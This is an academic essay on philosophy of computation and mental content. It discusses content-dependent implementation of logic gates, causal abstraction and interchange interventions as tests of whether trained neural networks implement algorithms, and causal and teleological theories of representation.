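Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation" suggests that content decides which function a device computes. Sprevak argues that we can't tell what the two-voltage gate computes until we know whether 5 volts represents true or false. Shagrir argues that a system can implement several automata at once, but in a given context we usually count only one of them as what it computes. Something has to determine which one, and Shagrir thinks it is the content of the system's states. On this view, computing requires content even though implementing an automaton doesn't.

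Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation* gives an example with a robot arm, which we can adapt to the two-voltage gate. The gate's inputs come from sensors on the left and right of the arm's gripping surface. If 5 volts stands for pressure, an output of 5 volts means there is pressure on both sides, and we would explain the arm's movements by saying the gate computes AND. If 0 volts stands for pressure, an output of 0 volts from the same gate means there is pressure on at least one side, and we would say it computes OR.

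Content can also determine how to group the three-range gate's voltages. Suppose a low input voltage goes with no contact, a medium one with light contact and a high one with firm contact. If the states are about whether contact is firm, only high should count as 1, and the gate computes AND. If they are about whether there is any contact, medium and high should both count as 1, and it computes OR. But the output carries both pieces of information. It is high when there is firm contact on both sides, and above the low range when there is any contact on either side. If the arm starts to close at any contact and stops once its grip is firm on both sides, it uses both, and content gives no reason to choose between AND and OR. Shagrir allows that more than one automaton may sometimes count. Still, content can decide between computations only if it is definite enough, which depends on what fixes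 content.

One objection is that gates respond to voltages, not to what the voltages are about. Shagrir agrees, but distinguishes how a process unfolds from how we should classify it. This seems right, since a dent's shape doesn't depend on whether a foot made it, but it is a footprint only if a foot did.

Another objection is that we can often change the content without changing the computation. In Sprevak's example, a program that plays chess and one that predicts the stock market are identical inside. Shagrir accepts the general point, and claims only that some changes of content do change the computation, because they regroup the physical states. The three-range gate is therefore better evidence for this view than the two-voltage gate, where a change of content doesn't change the grouping.

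Dewhurst, in *Rejecting the Received View*, objects that if content determines the computation, computing becomes observer-relative. In an example from Dennett, a vending machine made for American quarters also accepts Panamanian quarter-balboas, which have the same size, shape and weight. Some internal state switches on whenever the machine receives either coin. Whether that state represents quarters or quarter-balboas depends on things like which country the machine is in, and Dewhurst concludes that it depends on an external observer. This doesn't follow, because the machine's location is external to it but doesn't depend on anyone's mind. The vending machine's states probably do get their content from people, because people install it to collect a particular currency, but that is a special feature of vending machines.

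Dewhurst is right that if content fixes the computation, then computation is exactly as observer-independent as content is. If the castaway's brain states have original content, her brain computes without an interpreter, but if they don't, Searle's conclusion follows from Fodor's slogan. A theorist who accepts the slogan also can't use computation to explain where content comes from, because computation would presuppose content.

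Shagrir points out that defenders of the computational theory could get around this by saying that having a mind requires only implementing the right automaton, which doesn't involve content. They would then have to accept every automaton that the brain implements, including any that a content-based account would exclude.

### The mechanistic account

Piccinini's mechanistic account is an attempt to settle which function a device computes without appealing to content. According to Colombo and Piccinini, a computing system is a mechanism with the function of manipulating vehicles according to a rule that doesn't depend on what the vehicles are made of. The rule for an AND gate, for example, can apply to voltages or water pressures. Fingernails don't compute, because they don't have the function of following any such rule. A mechanism has this function because of what its computing contributes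 to an organism's goals, such as survival, or because of what it contributed in the past, through evolution or learning. Colombo and Piccinini take both kinds of contribution to be observer-independent, though Searle would deny that anything has a function unless somebody values what it does.

Shagrir counts Piccinini's recent work among accounts on which interpreting states as true or false is not part of computation. On such an account, the two-voltage gate performs one computation, whether we call it AND or OR. But leaving out this interpretation does not single out one computation for the three-range gate. According to Dewhurst, Piccinini accepts that this gate implements several computations and that which of them explains most depends on the context. Papayannopoulos and colleagues say that for Piccinini the relevant context is how the system interacts with its immediate surroundings.

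Suppose the gate's output controls a motor that starts only at 7 volts. The motor then responds the same way to low and medium outputs, so the AND description captures what the gate contributes. If the motor starts at 4 volts, it responds the same way to medium and high outputs, and the OR description is the right one. We can test which grouping matters without interpreting the voltages, by changing the output from low to medium and seeing whether the motor starts.

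Shagrir replies that we can extend the indeterminacy to the whole system. If the motor is off at low voltages, slow at medium ones and fast at high ones, we again have to decide which states to group together. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024), in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, therefore look beyond the mechanism to what it does in its environment. For example, if only fast movement lets an animal escape a predator, moving slowly is no better than standing still, and we can group the two together. In a different environment, moving slowly might also help, and then it seems best to say that the system has three digits. The mechanistic account can then count the three-way pattern as the computation, but it no longer yields the single two-digit function we were looking for.

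A mechanism could also have several functions, and Colombo and Piccinini acknowledge a dispute about whether functions introduce further indeterminacy. Still, the account shows that something outside a gate can determine what it computes without the gate's states being about anything.

### Only the physical pattern

Dewhurst thinks we shouldn't look outside the device at all. On this view, the two-voltage gate computes just the pattern of voltages in the first three columns of its table. AND and OR are descriptions we add afterwards, and they describe the same computation. Dewhurst points out that we can still distinguish this gate from its mirror image, which outputs 0 volts only when both inputs are 0 volts. Either could serve as an AND gate in some system, but if we connect both to the same pair of inputs, 0 and 5 volts, one outputs 0 volts and the other 5. The three-range gate likewise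 has three kinds of digit, and both two-digit descriptions leave something out.

This answer makes computation completely independent of observers, but it severely limits which systems count as computing the same function. Fresco and colleagues object that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would not compute the same function, nor would two electrical gates if one works at 0–10 volts and the other at 50–100. Dewhurst accepts that an adder built from three-range gates is not computationally equivalent to one built from two-range gates, although we can use both to add. He also admits that, taken to its extreme, the view might imply that no two physical systems are ever computationally equivalent, and he is unsure how best to respond. One possibility is to let experts decide which physical differences matter.

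It would be awkward for the computational theory of mind if particular voltages helped determine which computation a device performs, because Putnam's silicon creatures would then share no computations with the castaway, however similar their organisation.

Papayannopoulos and colleagues describe a less extreme version, which they attribute to Dimitri Coelho Mollo. It keeps all the distinctions the gate makes but ignores the medium. The three-range gate therefore has digits A, B and C, and a hydraulic copy computes the same function. This avoids the problem about silicon, but the theorist still has to say how much detail matters. Suppose the parts of a brain distinguish three levels of activity, and the parts of a silicon copy that behaves the same way distinguish only two. On this version the two perform different computations, and we would need a reason to think the difference matters for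 pain.

### Encoding and decoding

Horsman, Stepney, Wagner and Kendon (2014), in *When Does a Physical System Compute?*, define physical computing as the use of a physical system to predict the outcome of an abstract process. To find 3 + 4 on a calculator, someone encodes the numbers by pressing keys, lets the circuit run, and decodes the display. So physical computing requires a "computational entity" to do the encoding and decoding, though it need not be human.

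On this view, the two-voltage gate computes AND for a user who encodes "true" as 5 volts, and the three-range gate computes OR for a user who treats medium and high voltages as 1. The view also implies that a gate left in a drawer computes nothing. It is an attractive account of technology because it explains why we don't think of a falling stone as solving equations until somebody uses it to do so.

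This account is harder to apply to the castaway, whose brain has no separate user. She could be the entity that does the encoding and decoding. If these are mental acts, the regress of interpreters begins again. If they consist only in her senses producing certain brain states and her muscles responding to others, they don't require interpretation, but the account comes close to Piccinini's appeal to the wider mechanism. So a need for encoding and decoding makes computation observer-relative only if the entity has to understand what it is doing.

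### Which number a computer is thinking of

Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, argues that there is no fact about which number a computer is thinking of. Suppose a program doubles any number we enter, keeps the original in memory and has a clock that never repeats a reading. Entering 3 produces one series of states, ending with 3 and 6 in memory, and entering 5 produces another, ending with 5 and 10. The two series share no states, because each keeps its own input in memory, and neither repeats a state, because the clock reading always changes. We can therefore swap them by reading each state in either series as the state the other reaches at the same clock reading. Every step still follows the program's rule, so Stoica concludes that a computer thinking of 3 is equally thinking of 5.

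Stoica illustrates the idea with a program that checks whether two friends have divided some coins fairly. They have three 5-cent coins, two 10-cent coins and a 25-cent coin, worth 60 cents together. The program checks only the case in which one friend gets everything, and finds a difference of 60 cents. We can get the answer for any other division by transforming this result. For instance, if the second friend gets the 25-cent coin and one 5-cent coin, we subtract twice that friend's 30 cents from 60. The difference is zero, so that division is fair. Stoica takes this to show that the program had carried out all the other checks too, in an encrypted form.

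But to subtract twice 30, the transformation has to add 25 and 5, which is most of the work of checking the new division. Stoica replies to the objection that the transformation merely undoes one calculation and does another by saying that the transformation gets the answer in one direct step. But combining the two calculations into one formula doesn't show that the program had already done the second.

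The swap also ignores how the computer's memory is divided into parts. In binary, 3 is 011 and 5 is 101. If we exchange only these two numbers, the new first digit depends on all three physical digits. Chalmers requires each digit to correspond to a separate part of the machine, and the new first digit no longer does. Stoica objects that this requirement would make universal computers impossible, because they simulate machines whose parts are different from their own. But a universal machine can still give each part of the simulated machine its own stretch of memory, so we can relax the requirement without allowing every possible swap.

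Stoica also argues that human minds cannot be computations. If they were, each brain would support an enormous number of minds at once, nearly all with wildly inconsistent beliefs, and anyone with fairly consistent beliefs would be extraordinarily lucky. This argument assumes that every swap yields a mind, which anyone who thinks minds depend on the brain's causal parts will deny.

The calculator with swapped labels still supports a more modest conclusion, that the pattern of changes inside a machine does not, in general, determine which number the machine represents. This conclusion is about content, and it leaves open whether something outside the machine could determine that number.

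### Whether several true descriptions make computing observer-relative

On Curtis-Trudel's account, a system computes a given function only relative to a labelling scheme, but once we fix the scheme, there is just one answer to what it computes. Speed is relative in a similar way. A train can be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground and at 20 relative to another train. We choose which speed to mention, but each would be the same even if nobody measured it.

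The three-range gate shows why a device can compute several functions without its computation being observer-relative in Searle's sense. The gate's output is high exactly when both inputs are high, and low exactly when both are low. Both facts would hold even if the gate had formed by accident on an uninhabited planet, where a banknote would be worth nothing. An observer can choose which fact to describe, but that choice doesn't make either one true.

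Fresco and colleagues speculate that brains exploit indeterminacy, which they don't regard as a defect. A single structure could serve several purposes by computing several functions at once. If so, computing several functions would be useful even to an animal with no concept of AND or OR.

If one system implements several computations, that can still be a problem for a theory of mind. Suppose implementing one automaton is enough for pain and implementing another is enough for contentment, and the castaway's brain implements both under different groupings. We can't end her pain by choosing the other description. The theorist could accept that there may be two minds, as Chalmers does for a computer running two programs. Or they could hold that pain depends on the finer pattern that includes both groupings, as the full table for the three-range gate includes both AND and OR. Neither response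 requires an observer, but the second means giving up the claim that the coarser automaton was enough for pain.

If the descriptions differ only in their labels, there is no such conflict about pain, because the physical grouping is the same whichever state we call true. Relabeling is a bigger problem for Fodor's account of belief. The belief that it is raining *and* cold can be false when the belief that it is raining *or* cold is true. If part of the castaway's brain is an AND gate rather than an OR gate only because of the labels, the pattern of activity there can't determine which of the two she believes.

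## Whether a trained neural network implements one algorithm or many

The gates in the last section have so few parts that we can list everything they do. A trained neural network can have billions of weights, and usually nobody decided which algorithm it should follow. But researchers can record every activation in it and set any activation to any value, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. They can therefore test by experiment whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm, while Putnam and Chalmers could only argue about whether a rock does. The answer depends on how freely the researchers may translate activations into the steps of the algorithm.

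### Two pairs of objects

Geiger and colleagues discuss a task that the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. A pair of diamonds and a pair of smiling faces are alike because the objects match in both pairs. A diamond with a circle and a smiling face with a frowning one are also alike because the objects differ in both pairs. A pair of diamonds and a smiling face with a frowning one are not alike because only the diamonds match. Humans and chimpanzees can do this task, but pigeons have not managed it. Some psychologists argued that it needs a symbolic architecture and that neural networks would fail on unfamiliar objects, but trained networks have since succeeded.

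An obvious algorithm compares the first pair, compares the second pair, and then compares the two results. A network might get the same answers in some other way, so we can't tell from its answers whether it uses this algorithm. We have to find out what happens between its input and its output.

On Geiger and colleagues' account, a network implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. An *alignment map* translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables, such as "the first pair matches". If we intervene on the network and translate the result, we must get what the algorithm gives under the matching intervention. Writing N for the network, A for the algorithm, f for the map, i for an intervention on the network and i* for the matching one on the algorithm:

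```
f(result of N under i) = result of A under i*
```

This is the same commuting diagram as in the simple mapping account, except that it must also hold when we intervene on the system.

### A network with thirteen variables

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small network whose weights they chose by hand. It has four inputs, two hidden layers of four nodes each, and one output. Each input is 0 or 1, and R is the function from the first section, which turns negative numbers into zero.

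```
h1 = R(x1 − x2)      k1 = R(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)
h2 = R(x2 − x1)      k2 = R(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2)
h3 = R(x3 − x4)      k3 = R(h1 + h2)
h4 = R(x4 − x3)      k4 = R(h3 + h4)

y = R(k1 + k2 − 0.99·k3 − 0.99·k4)
```

An output of zero means the pairs are alike, and a positive output means they aren't. The minus signs in the last line are essential, though they seem to be missing from the matrix in Geiger and colleagues' text. With plus signs, two mismatched pairs would give 1.98, even though the pairs are alike. The example simplifies a larger network in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a longer account by Geiger, Icard and several others. The formula for that network subtracts the last two terms.

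| | Inputs 1, 0, 0, 1 (neither pair matches) | Inputs 1, 1, 1, 0 (only the first pair matches) |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Second hidden layer | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Total at the output node | −0.99 − 0.99 = −1.98 | 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 |
| Output | 0, so alike | 0.01, so not alike |

The alignment map for this network gives the algorithm's first comparison the value "same" if nodes h1 and h2 are equal, and "different" otherwise. Nodes h3 and h4 determine the second comparison in the same way. The second hidden layer doesn't correspond to anything in the algorithm.

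We can test the map with an *interchange intervention*, which runs the network on one input but replaces some activations with those from a run on another. Suppose we run the network on 1, 0, 0, 1 and give h1 and h2 the values they have when the input is 1, 1, 1, 0. The first hidden layer changes from 1, 0, 0, 1 to 0, 0, 0, 1. The second layer becomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and the output becomes 0.01, which means "not alike". In the algorithm, the matching intervention sets the first comparison to "same" and leaves the second at "different", so the algorithm also outputs "not alike".

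One matching swap could be luck, so every such swap has to match. The larger network in *Causal Abstraction* distinguishes three shapes, which gives 81 possible inputs and more than half a million ways of replacing both comparisons at once. A computer check showed that the network and the algorithm agree in every case. When the match is imperfect, researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

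### Rotated codes

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger and colleagues report that an earlier study looked for the same algorithm in a trained network and found separate groups of nodes for the two comparisons only after rotating the activations.

*Causal Abstraction* illustrates this with a small network that computes AND from two inputs, but whose two hidden nodes store the inputs in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees. The first node's activation is about 0.94 times the first input plus 0.34 times the second, and the second node's is about 0.94 times the second input minus 0.34 times the first. The nodes are at 1.28 and 0.60 when both inputs are 1, and at 0.34 and 0.94 when the first input is 0 and the second is 1. Neither node represents the first input by itself, because changing only that input requires changing both nodes. If we rotate the axes back by 20 degrees, the two cases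 become (1, 1) and (0, 1), and we can change the first coordinate without changing the second. The output node also undoes the rotation, by taking a weighted sum of the two nodes that equals 2 only when both inputs are 1.

In a large network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so researchers train a map to find it, a method called distributed alignment search. For each pair of inputs, they translate the activations into the new coordinates, swap one or more coordinates, translate back, and let the network finish running. They then adjust the map, keeping the network's weights fixed, so that the network's answer comes closer to the algorithm's. Rotations are *linear* maps because each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones.

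Researchers disagree about whether rotated directions or single nodes are the natural units. *Causal Abstraction* holds that single nodes can't be the units of analysis because they often help to represent several concepts at once. There is good reason to expect nodes to be special, though, because R acts on each one separately. Rotating the activations, applying R and rotating back generally gives a different result from applying R alone. The nodes therefore differ from other sets of axes, but this doesn't show whether training puts one concept in each. *Causal Abstraction* sensibly treats any choice of units as a hypothesis that experiments could refute.

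### An idle part

Rotations are a small subset of the maps the definition allows. The translation only has to be one-to-one, so that no information is lost, and some odd maps meet that requirement.

Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit for the two-pairs task with two inner parts. The first part records whether the first pair matches, but nothing else in the circuit responds to it. The second part computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. The circuit never compares the second pair separately and never compares two comparisons. But we can define its "second comparison" as "same" when the two parts agree and "different" otherwise. If the first pair matches and the second doesn't, the first part is at 1 and the second at 0, so the definition correctly gives "different". It is also correct in the other cases, and under this translation the circuit matches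 the three-step algorithm exactly.

The oddity is that intervening on the first comparison adds a step that the circuit never had. Setting the first part to 0 isn't enough to set that comparison to "different", because that wouldn't change the output. We also have to replace the rule that governs the second part with a new one that uses only the second pair and returns "alike" when that pair doesn't match.

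### Any algorithm for the task

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that this kind of thing is possible quite generally, given five assumptions about the network.

1. Its possible inputs can be put in a list, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and of digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
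3. At every layer, each possible answer is one that some setting of the activations would clearly produce.
4. The network has enough layers and nodes to fit in the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one node to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network under some alignment map. This result covers interchange interventions, including those whose values come from runs in which we have already intervened.

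The proof relies on there being more real numbers than inputs. This lets the map give each pattern of activations a set of coordinates, each of which identifies the whole pattern by itself. The coordinate that stands for "the first pair matches" therefore encodes the entire input, and we can read off from it whether the first pair matches. When we replace that coordinate's value with its value from another run, the coordinates no longer all encode the same input. No ordinary run produces such a mixture, so the map can translate it back into any activations that aren't already in use, and we can choose ones that make the network give the algorithm's answer.

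Chalmers imagined a system in which every part records the states of all the parts. It passed his test in a similar way, but its records would soon need more room than the known universe contains. The network in the theorem needs no extra room for its records, because a single real number has infinitely many digits. Activations in a real computer have finitely many digits, so no single coordinate could identify every possible text. The theorem therefore applies to an idealised network, and we need experiments to find out how far real networks behave the same way.

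The theorem is also narrower than Putnam's claim about rocks, since it doesn't imply that a network that sorts pictures also implements an algorithm for chess. It implies that there is no fact about how the network reaches its answers, though there is still a fact about what those answers are. Functionalism would then amount to behaviourism, as it would under Putnam's claim about machines with inputs and outputs.

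Chalmers requires a separate region for each variable. This would exclude the bad translations, because the proof's map spreads every variable over a whole layer. But it would also exclude the good one, because the rotation that reveals the three-step algorithm in a trained network spreads them the same way.

### The experiments

Sutter and colleagues then looked for such maps in practice. For their non-linear maps, they used neural networks that can also run backwards, which can translate activations into the algorithm's variables and back again. They could make these maps more powerful by adding layers and nodes.

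One set of experiments used the two-pairs task and a network with three hidden layers of sixteen nodes each. With rotations, the accuracy for the three-step algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which would ordinarily suggest that the two comparisons are easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, the accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most powerful map also reached over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

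For the other set, they used Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. Saved versions of these models let researchers follow them through training. A typical sentence says that Juana and Kristi have found a mango, then breaks off after "Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first checks whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned, then names the other one. Only the two larger models learned to give the right name, and only after some training. But with non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues got 100% interchange accuracy on models of every size with random weights.

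These random models fall outside the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A network that can't do the task can still pass a test of how it does it, because a swap usually produces activations that the network would not have reached by itself. Training on a million interventions can adjust the map so that these activations lead to the right name. The network only has to keep enough information about the sentence and be capable of producing either name.

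Non-linear maps did not always succeed. A third algorithm for the two-pairs task copies the first object and does everything else in a single step. No map, linear or not, scored much above 50% with this algorithm, which is about what guessing would achieve. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those examples, but when they trained it on 1.28 million, it scored no higher than 55%. They think the map was too small to learn the complicated translation that the proof describes. So even where the theorem guarantees that a map exists, researchers may not be able to find it.

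### Is control enough?

Geiger and colleagues see the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's, but they also suggest a more optimistic reading. We can use each map to control the network in terms we understand, such as "make it treat the first pair as matching". On an influential view of causal explanation, explaining something means identifying what we could change to get a different result. If we only want to explain one precisely defined behaviour, they are inclined to accept that any such map is enough for implementation.

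This is reasonable if the aim is to steer a network, but it isn't enough for the computational theory of mind. Suppose the castaway's pain consists in a certain algorithm. A surgeon with unlimited skill might make her brain go through the algorithm's steps by rewiring it at each stage, but that wouldn't mean her brain was going through them before the surgeon arrived. The idle circuit is a case of this kind. Fixing its first part at 0 or 1 never changes an answer, whereas fixing the first comparison in the three-step algorithm produces mistakes. The permissive definition leaves out this difference, which is in the systems themselves.

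Geiger and colleagues acknowledge the strong intuition that the idle circuit doesn't really implement the algorithm. To respect that intuition, we need to restrict which maps are allowed. A restriction helps the theory only if it reflects something about the network, not just what researchers find convenient.

### Allowing only rotations

The most common restriction is to linear maps. Sutter and colleagues tested it on networks whose algorithms they knew. Given three pairs of objects, the networks had to answer "yes" if the second pair matched and at least one of the others did too. One method checks whether the first and second pairs both match and whether the second and third both match, then answers "yes" if either check succeeds. Another checks whether the second pair matches and whether the first or third does, then answers "yes" only if both checks succeed. They trained one network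 so that chosen nodes in its second layer held the intermediate results of the first method, and trained another network in the same way for the second method.

| | Maps that use single nodes or rotations | Non-linear maps |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the first method | Apparently perfect for the first method, about 75% for the second | Almost no difference between the methods |
| Network trained on the second method | Apparently perfect for the second method, about 65% for the first | Perfect for both |

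The restricted maps revealed a fact about each network that the unrestricted maps obscured. But the experimenters had put the intermediate results in particular nodes, where restricted maps were certain to find them. Without that intervention, a network might store its results differently. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, in which a vector's direction encodes the symbol and its length encodes the symbol's place in the sequence, so no rotation can separate the two.

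It is less clear how often this happens in large language models. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained language model stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues, however, cite evidence that these models encode some things non-linearly, such as the days of the week, which one study found arranged in a circle. The disagreement is partly about what counts as linear. Some researchers count the circle as linear because it lies in a plane that a rotation can separate from everything else.

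The network's own structure gives a reason to favour linear maps. Each node begins by taking a weighted sum of the activations in the previous layer, so it can read a result in one step if that result lies along a single direction. An experimenter who looks for linear codes is therefore looking for what the rest of the network can easily use. This doesn't justify ignoring all other codes, because several layers together can read more complicated ones. Sutter and colleagues also found that rotations sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even a rotation can learn part of the answer.

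### Preferring simpler maps

We could instead allow every map but prefer simpler ones. Sutter and colleagues followed the largest Pythia model through training. An eight-layer map was nearly perfectly accurate at every stage, even before training began. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later, and rotations came close only at the end, with their accuracy rising roughly as the model's own performance improved.

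This trend is a fact about the network, at least given this measure of complexity. The experimenters used the same kinds of map throughout, so the change was in the model. As it learned the task, it came to hold the relevant distinction in a form that simpler maps could capture.

The trend provides no cutoff beyond which a map is too complicated. Sutter and colleagues say there is no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity, and they compare the problem to an older one about *probes*, small programs trained to read a piece of information off a network's activations. A powerful enough probe can compute the answer itself, and researchers never agreed on how powerful a probe should be.

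But we may not need an exact limit. The eight-layer map does just as well on an untrained model as on a trained one, so its success isn't evidence about what training produced. The map itself performs the computation, like Stoica's transformation of the coin problem, which had to add up the coins it was supposed to find already added. If a one-layer map fails on the untrained model and succeeds on the trained one, the difference has to come from the model. This comparison doesn't show that the trained model uses only the proposed algorithm, but it controls for most of what the map contributes.

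### Trying new inputs

Geiger and colleagues put most weight on generalisation. If a child uses the three-step algorithm to solve the two-pairs task with shapes and faces, we can expect her to solve it with up and down arrows too, as long as she can tell them apart. If she fails, we should conclude that she wasn't making a general comparison of sameness. Similarly, a good alignment map should keep working on inputs it wasn't trained on.

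Sutter and colleagues tried this with the sentences about gifts. In their main experiment, the test sentences were new but could include names from the sentences used to train the map. When they tested with entirely different names, they could no longer find a map that worked for the random model. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the rotation did reasonably well. So the perfect scores on the random model may have depended on familiar names, whereas the trained model has something that carries over to new ones.

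This is probably the best of the three replies, because tests on the network can show that the analyst is wrong. Analysts decide which new inputs to try, and Geiger and colleagues stress that a good explanation depends on what its users want to know. But once analysts have chosen the inputs, they cannot decide whether the map works on them. Geiger and colleagues also cite work in which researchers used linear maps to find a model's variables and could then predict its behavior on altered versions of a task, for instance when a price was in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

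Generalisation still doesn't always pick out one algorithm. In the experiment with three pairs of objects, Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on new examples of the same kind as before, and the non-linear maps fitted both methods. A harder test, like the one with new names, might separate the two methods, though two algorithms that share most of their steps could both pass it.

### More than one algorithm

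Sutter and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Maxime Méloux, Silviu Maniu, François Portet and Maxime Peyrard, which reports that several algorithms can align with the same network and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it. So finding an algorithm that passes the test doesn't show that no other algorithm would pass, or that this one aligns with only one part of the network.

Whether a network implements all the algorithms that fit it depends on why they fit. When the map supplies steps that the network doesn't perform, as it did for the random Pythia models, we have no reason to think the network implements the algorithm. But two algorithms can also fit because each describes something that happens in the network. One may describe the same steps in more detail, or the two may group the activations differently, as AND and OR do with the three-range gate. The network then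 implements both, independently of any observer.

A computational theorist can accept that, but has to say which restrictions on maps matter for having a mind. The reasons for favouring linear codes come from how artificial networks work, and Geiger and colleagues expect that the right restrictions for brains may be quite different.

The experiments also don't establish what the variables are about. Geiger and colleagues say that h3 and h4 together represent whether two faces have the same expression, because of their role between input and output. But this assumes that the inputs already represent faces. If we connected the same thirteen variables to two coin detectors and two light switches, every swap would give the same result, and h3 and h4 would have nothing to do with faces.

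## What would give a machine's states a meaning of their own

If the states of the thirteen-variable network are about anything, something outside the network seems to determine what they are about. Philosophers have developed several theories of what that could be, mostly with people and animals in mind, but the theories can apply to machines too.

Most of these theories try to explain original content, so they can't appeal to anyone's interpretation. If we said that a pattern of neural firing is about cats because the person *means* cats by it, we would be assuming what we set out to explain. A theory also has to allow for mistakes. Someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street may take it for a cat. That is a mistake only if the person's state means "cat" and not "cat or paper", and it is surprisingly hard to explain why it means "cat".

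### Searle's three kinds of intentionality

"Intentionality" is the philosophers' word for aboutness, and Searle distinguishes three uses of it. Jafarov (2019), in *Intentionality and Perception*, explains them with Searle's three sentences about thirst. If I haven't drunk anything all day and say that I am thirsty, I ascribe to myself a real desire for water, which Searle calls *intrinsic* intentionality. If I say that my lawn is thirsty, I am speaking metaphorically, because the lawn absorbs water but doesn't want any. It has only *as-if* intentionality, which Searle doesn't count as a kind of intentionality. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" really means that the speaker is very thirsty, but only because French speakers use it that way, so its intentionality is *derived*.

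Searle argues that anyone who rejects the distinction between intrinsic and as-if intentionality will have to say that everything has a mind, since everything behaves with some regularity, as if it were following a rule. Dennett rejects the distinction, but he had already considered this problem. His example is a lectern that could be said to believe it stands at the centre of the civilised world and to want above all to stay there. Physics already explains why the lectern doesn't move, and the belief and desire would add nothing to that explanation, so Dennett sees no reason to ascribe them. Jafarov concludes that Searle's objection is unfair to Dennett, which seems right.

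We can use Searle's division to classify a thirsty person, a lawn and a sentence as he would, but it doesn't explain what makes the person's desire about water, beyond identifying the desire as a biological feature of a brain.

### Causes and mistakes

A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because Judy was in front of the camera. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the recent interest in causal theories to Dennis Stampe, who argued in 1977 that likeness could not explain such cases.

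The simplest causal theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose a fox in poor light puts someone in the state that dogs usually cause. Foxes are then among the causes of that state, so the theory implies that the state represents dogs or foxes and that the person has made no mistake. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*. The problem also arises without any mistake. The question "What kind of animal is Fido?" can make someone think of a dog, but the thought isn't about the question.

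We could count only what causes the state under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. That might exclude the fox, but it wouldn't exclude the question or the pattern of light on the person's retina, which comes between the dog and the brain even in good light.

Fred Dretske began with a stricter relation than causation. A state *indicates* something if, given the background conditions, the state never occurs without it. A doorbell's ringing indicates that someone is at the door as long as only people press the button. If squirrels started pressing it too, the ringing would no longer indicate a visitor. Indication can't be mistaken, but representation can, so Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A state can misrepresent because it can fail to perform its function, as a heart can fail to pump.

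Dretske tested this idea on the case of marine bacteria that can't tolerate oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field and so guide them down into sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. This is a mistake only if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is less oxygen. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they are working correctly.

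Dretske's solution at the time was that only a creature that learns can have states with definite content. Such a creature can keep finding new ways to detect the same thing, so no fixed list of smells, sounds or patterns of light could be what its state is about. Barry Loewer replied that learning stops at death, which makes the list finite. Fodor raised a more general objection to basing content on learning. Suppose a student learns to recognise dogs, finishes the course, and then takes a fox for a dog. The same fox would have had the same effect a day before the course ended, so we could just as well say that the student learned to recognise things that are either dogs or foxes. We could answer that the teacher had dogs in mind, but then the content would come from the teacher. The same worry arises for neural networks, because engineers choose what to train them on.

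Fodor's own theory, *asymmetric dependence*, doesn't mention learning or functions. A state X means "dog" if it meets three conditions.

1. It is a law that dogs cause X.
2. Anything else that causes X does so only because dogs do, and dogs don't cause X only because it does.
3. This dependence holds at the time in question, and is not just a matter of how the connections arose.

Foxes cause X only because people confuse them with dogs. If dogs stopped causing X, foxes would stop too, but dogs would still cause X if we got better at recognising foxes. The last condition deals with cases like Pavlov's, in which a bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier. Fodor's theory shouldn't imply that salivation means food, because it doesn't.

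An electrode in the brain could produce X whether or not dogs do, and surgeons could probably produce almost any brain state this way. If so, hardly any state meets the theory's second condition. Critics also ask why foxes should cause X only because dogs do. Answering that X means "dog" and we mistake foxes for dogs would assume the content the theory was supposed to explain.

If a causal theory succeeded, content would be observer-independent, because a state's causes, and how those causes depend on one another, are the same whatever anyone thinks. But none of these theories has won general acceptance, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a recurring suspicion that they assume the meaning they are supposed to explain.

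### The frog and the fly

A column of mercury in a glass tube rises and falls with both the temperature and the pressure of the air. Whether it measures temperature or pressure depends on its function, which its users assign. *Teleosemantics* is the view that content depends on functions that nobody assigned. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* gives the usual definition, on which a trait's function is the effect that explains why natural selection recently favoured it. The function of salivary glands, for example, is to secrete saliva.

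The standard example is a frog, which snaps its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In its natural habitat, this usually gets it a fly. Some state in the frog's visual system triggers the snap, and supporters of teleosemantics disagree about what that state represents.

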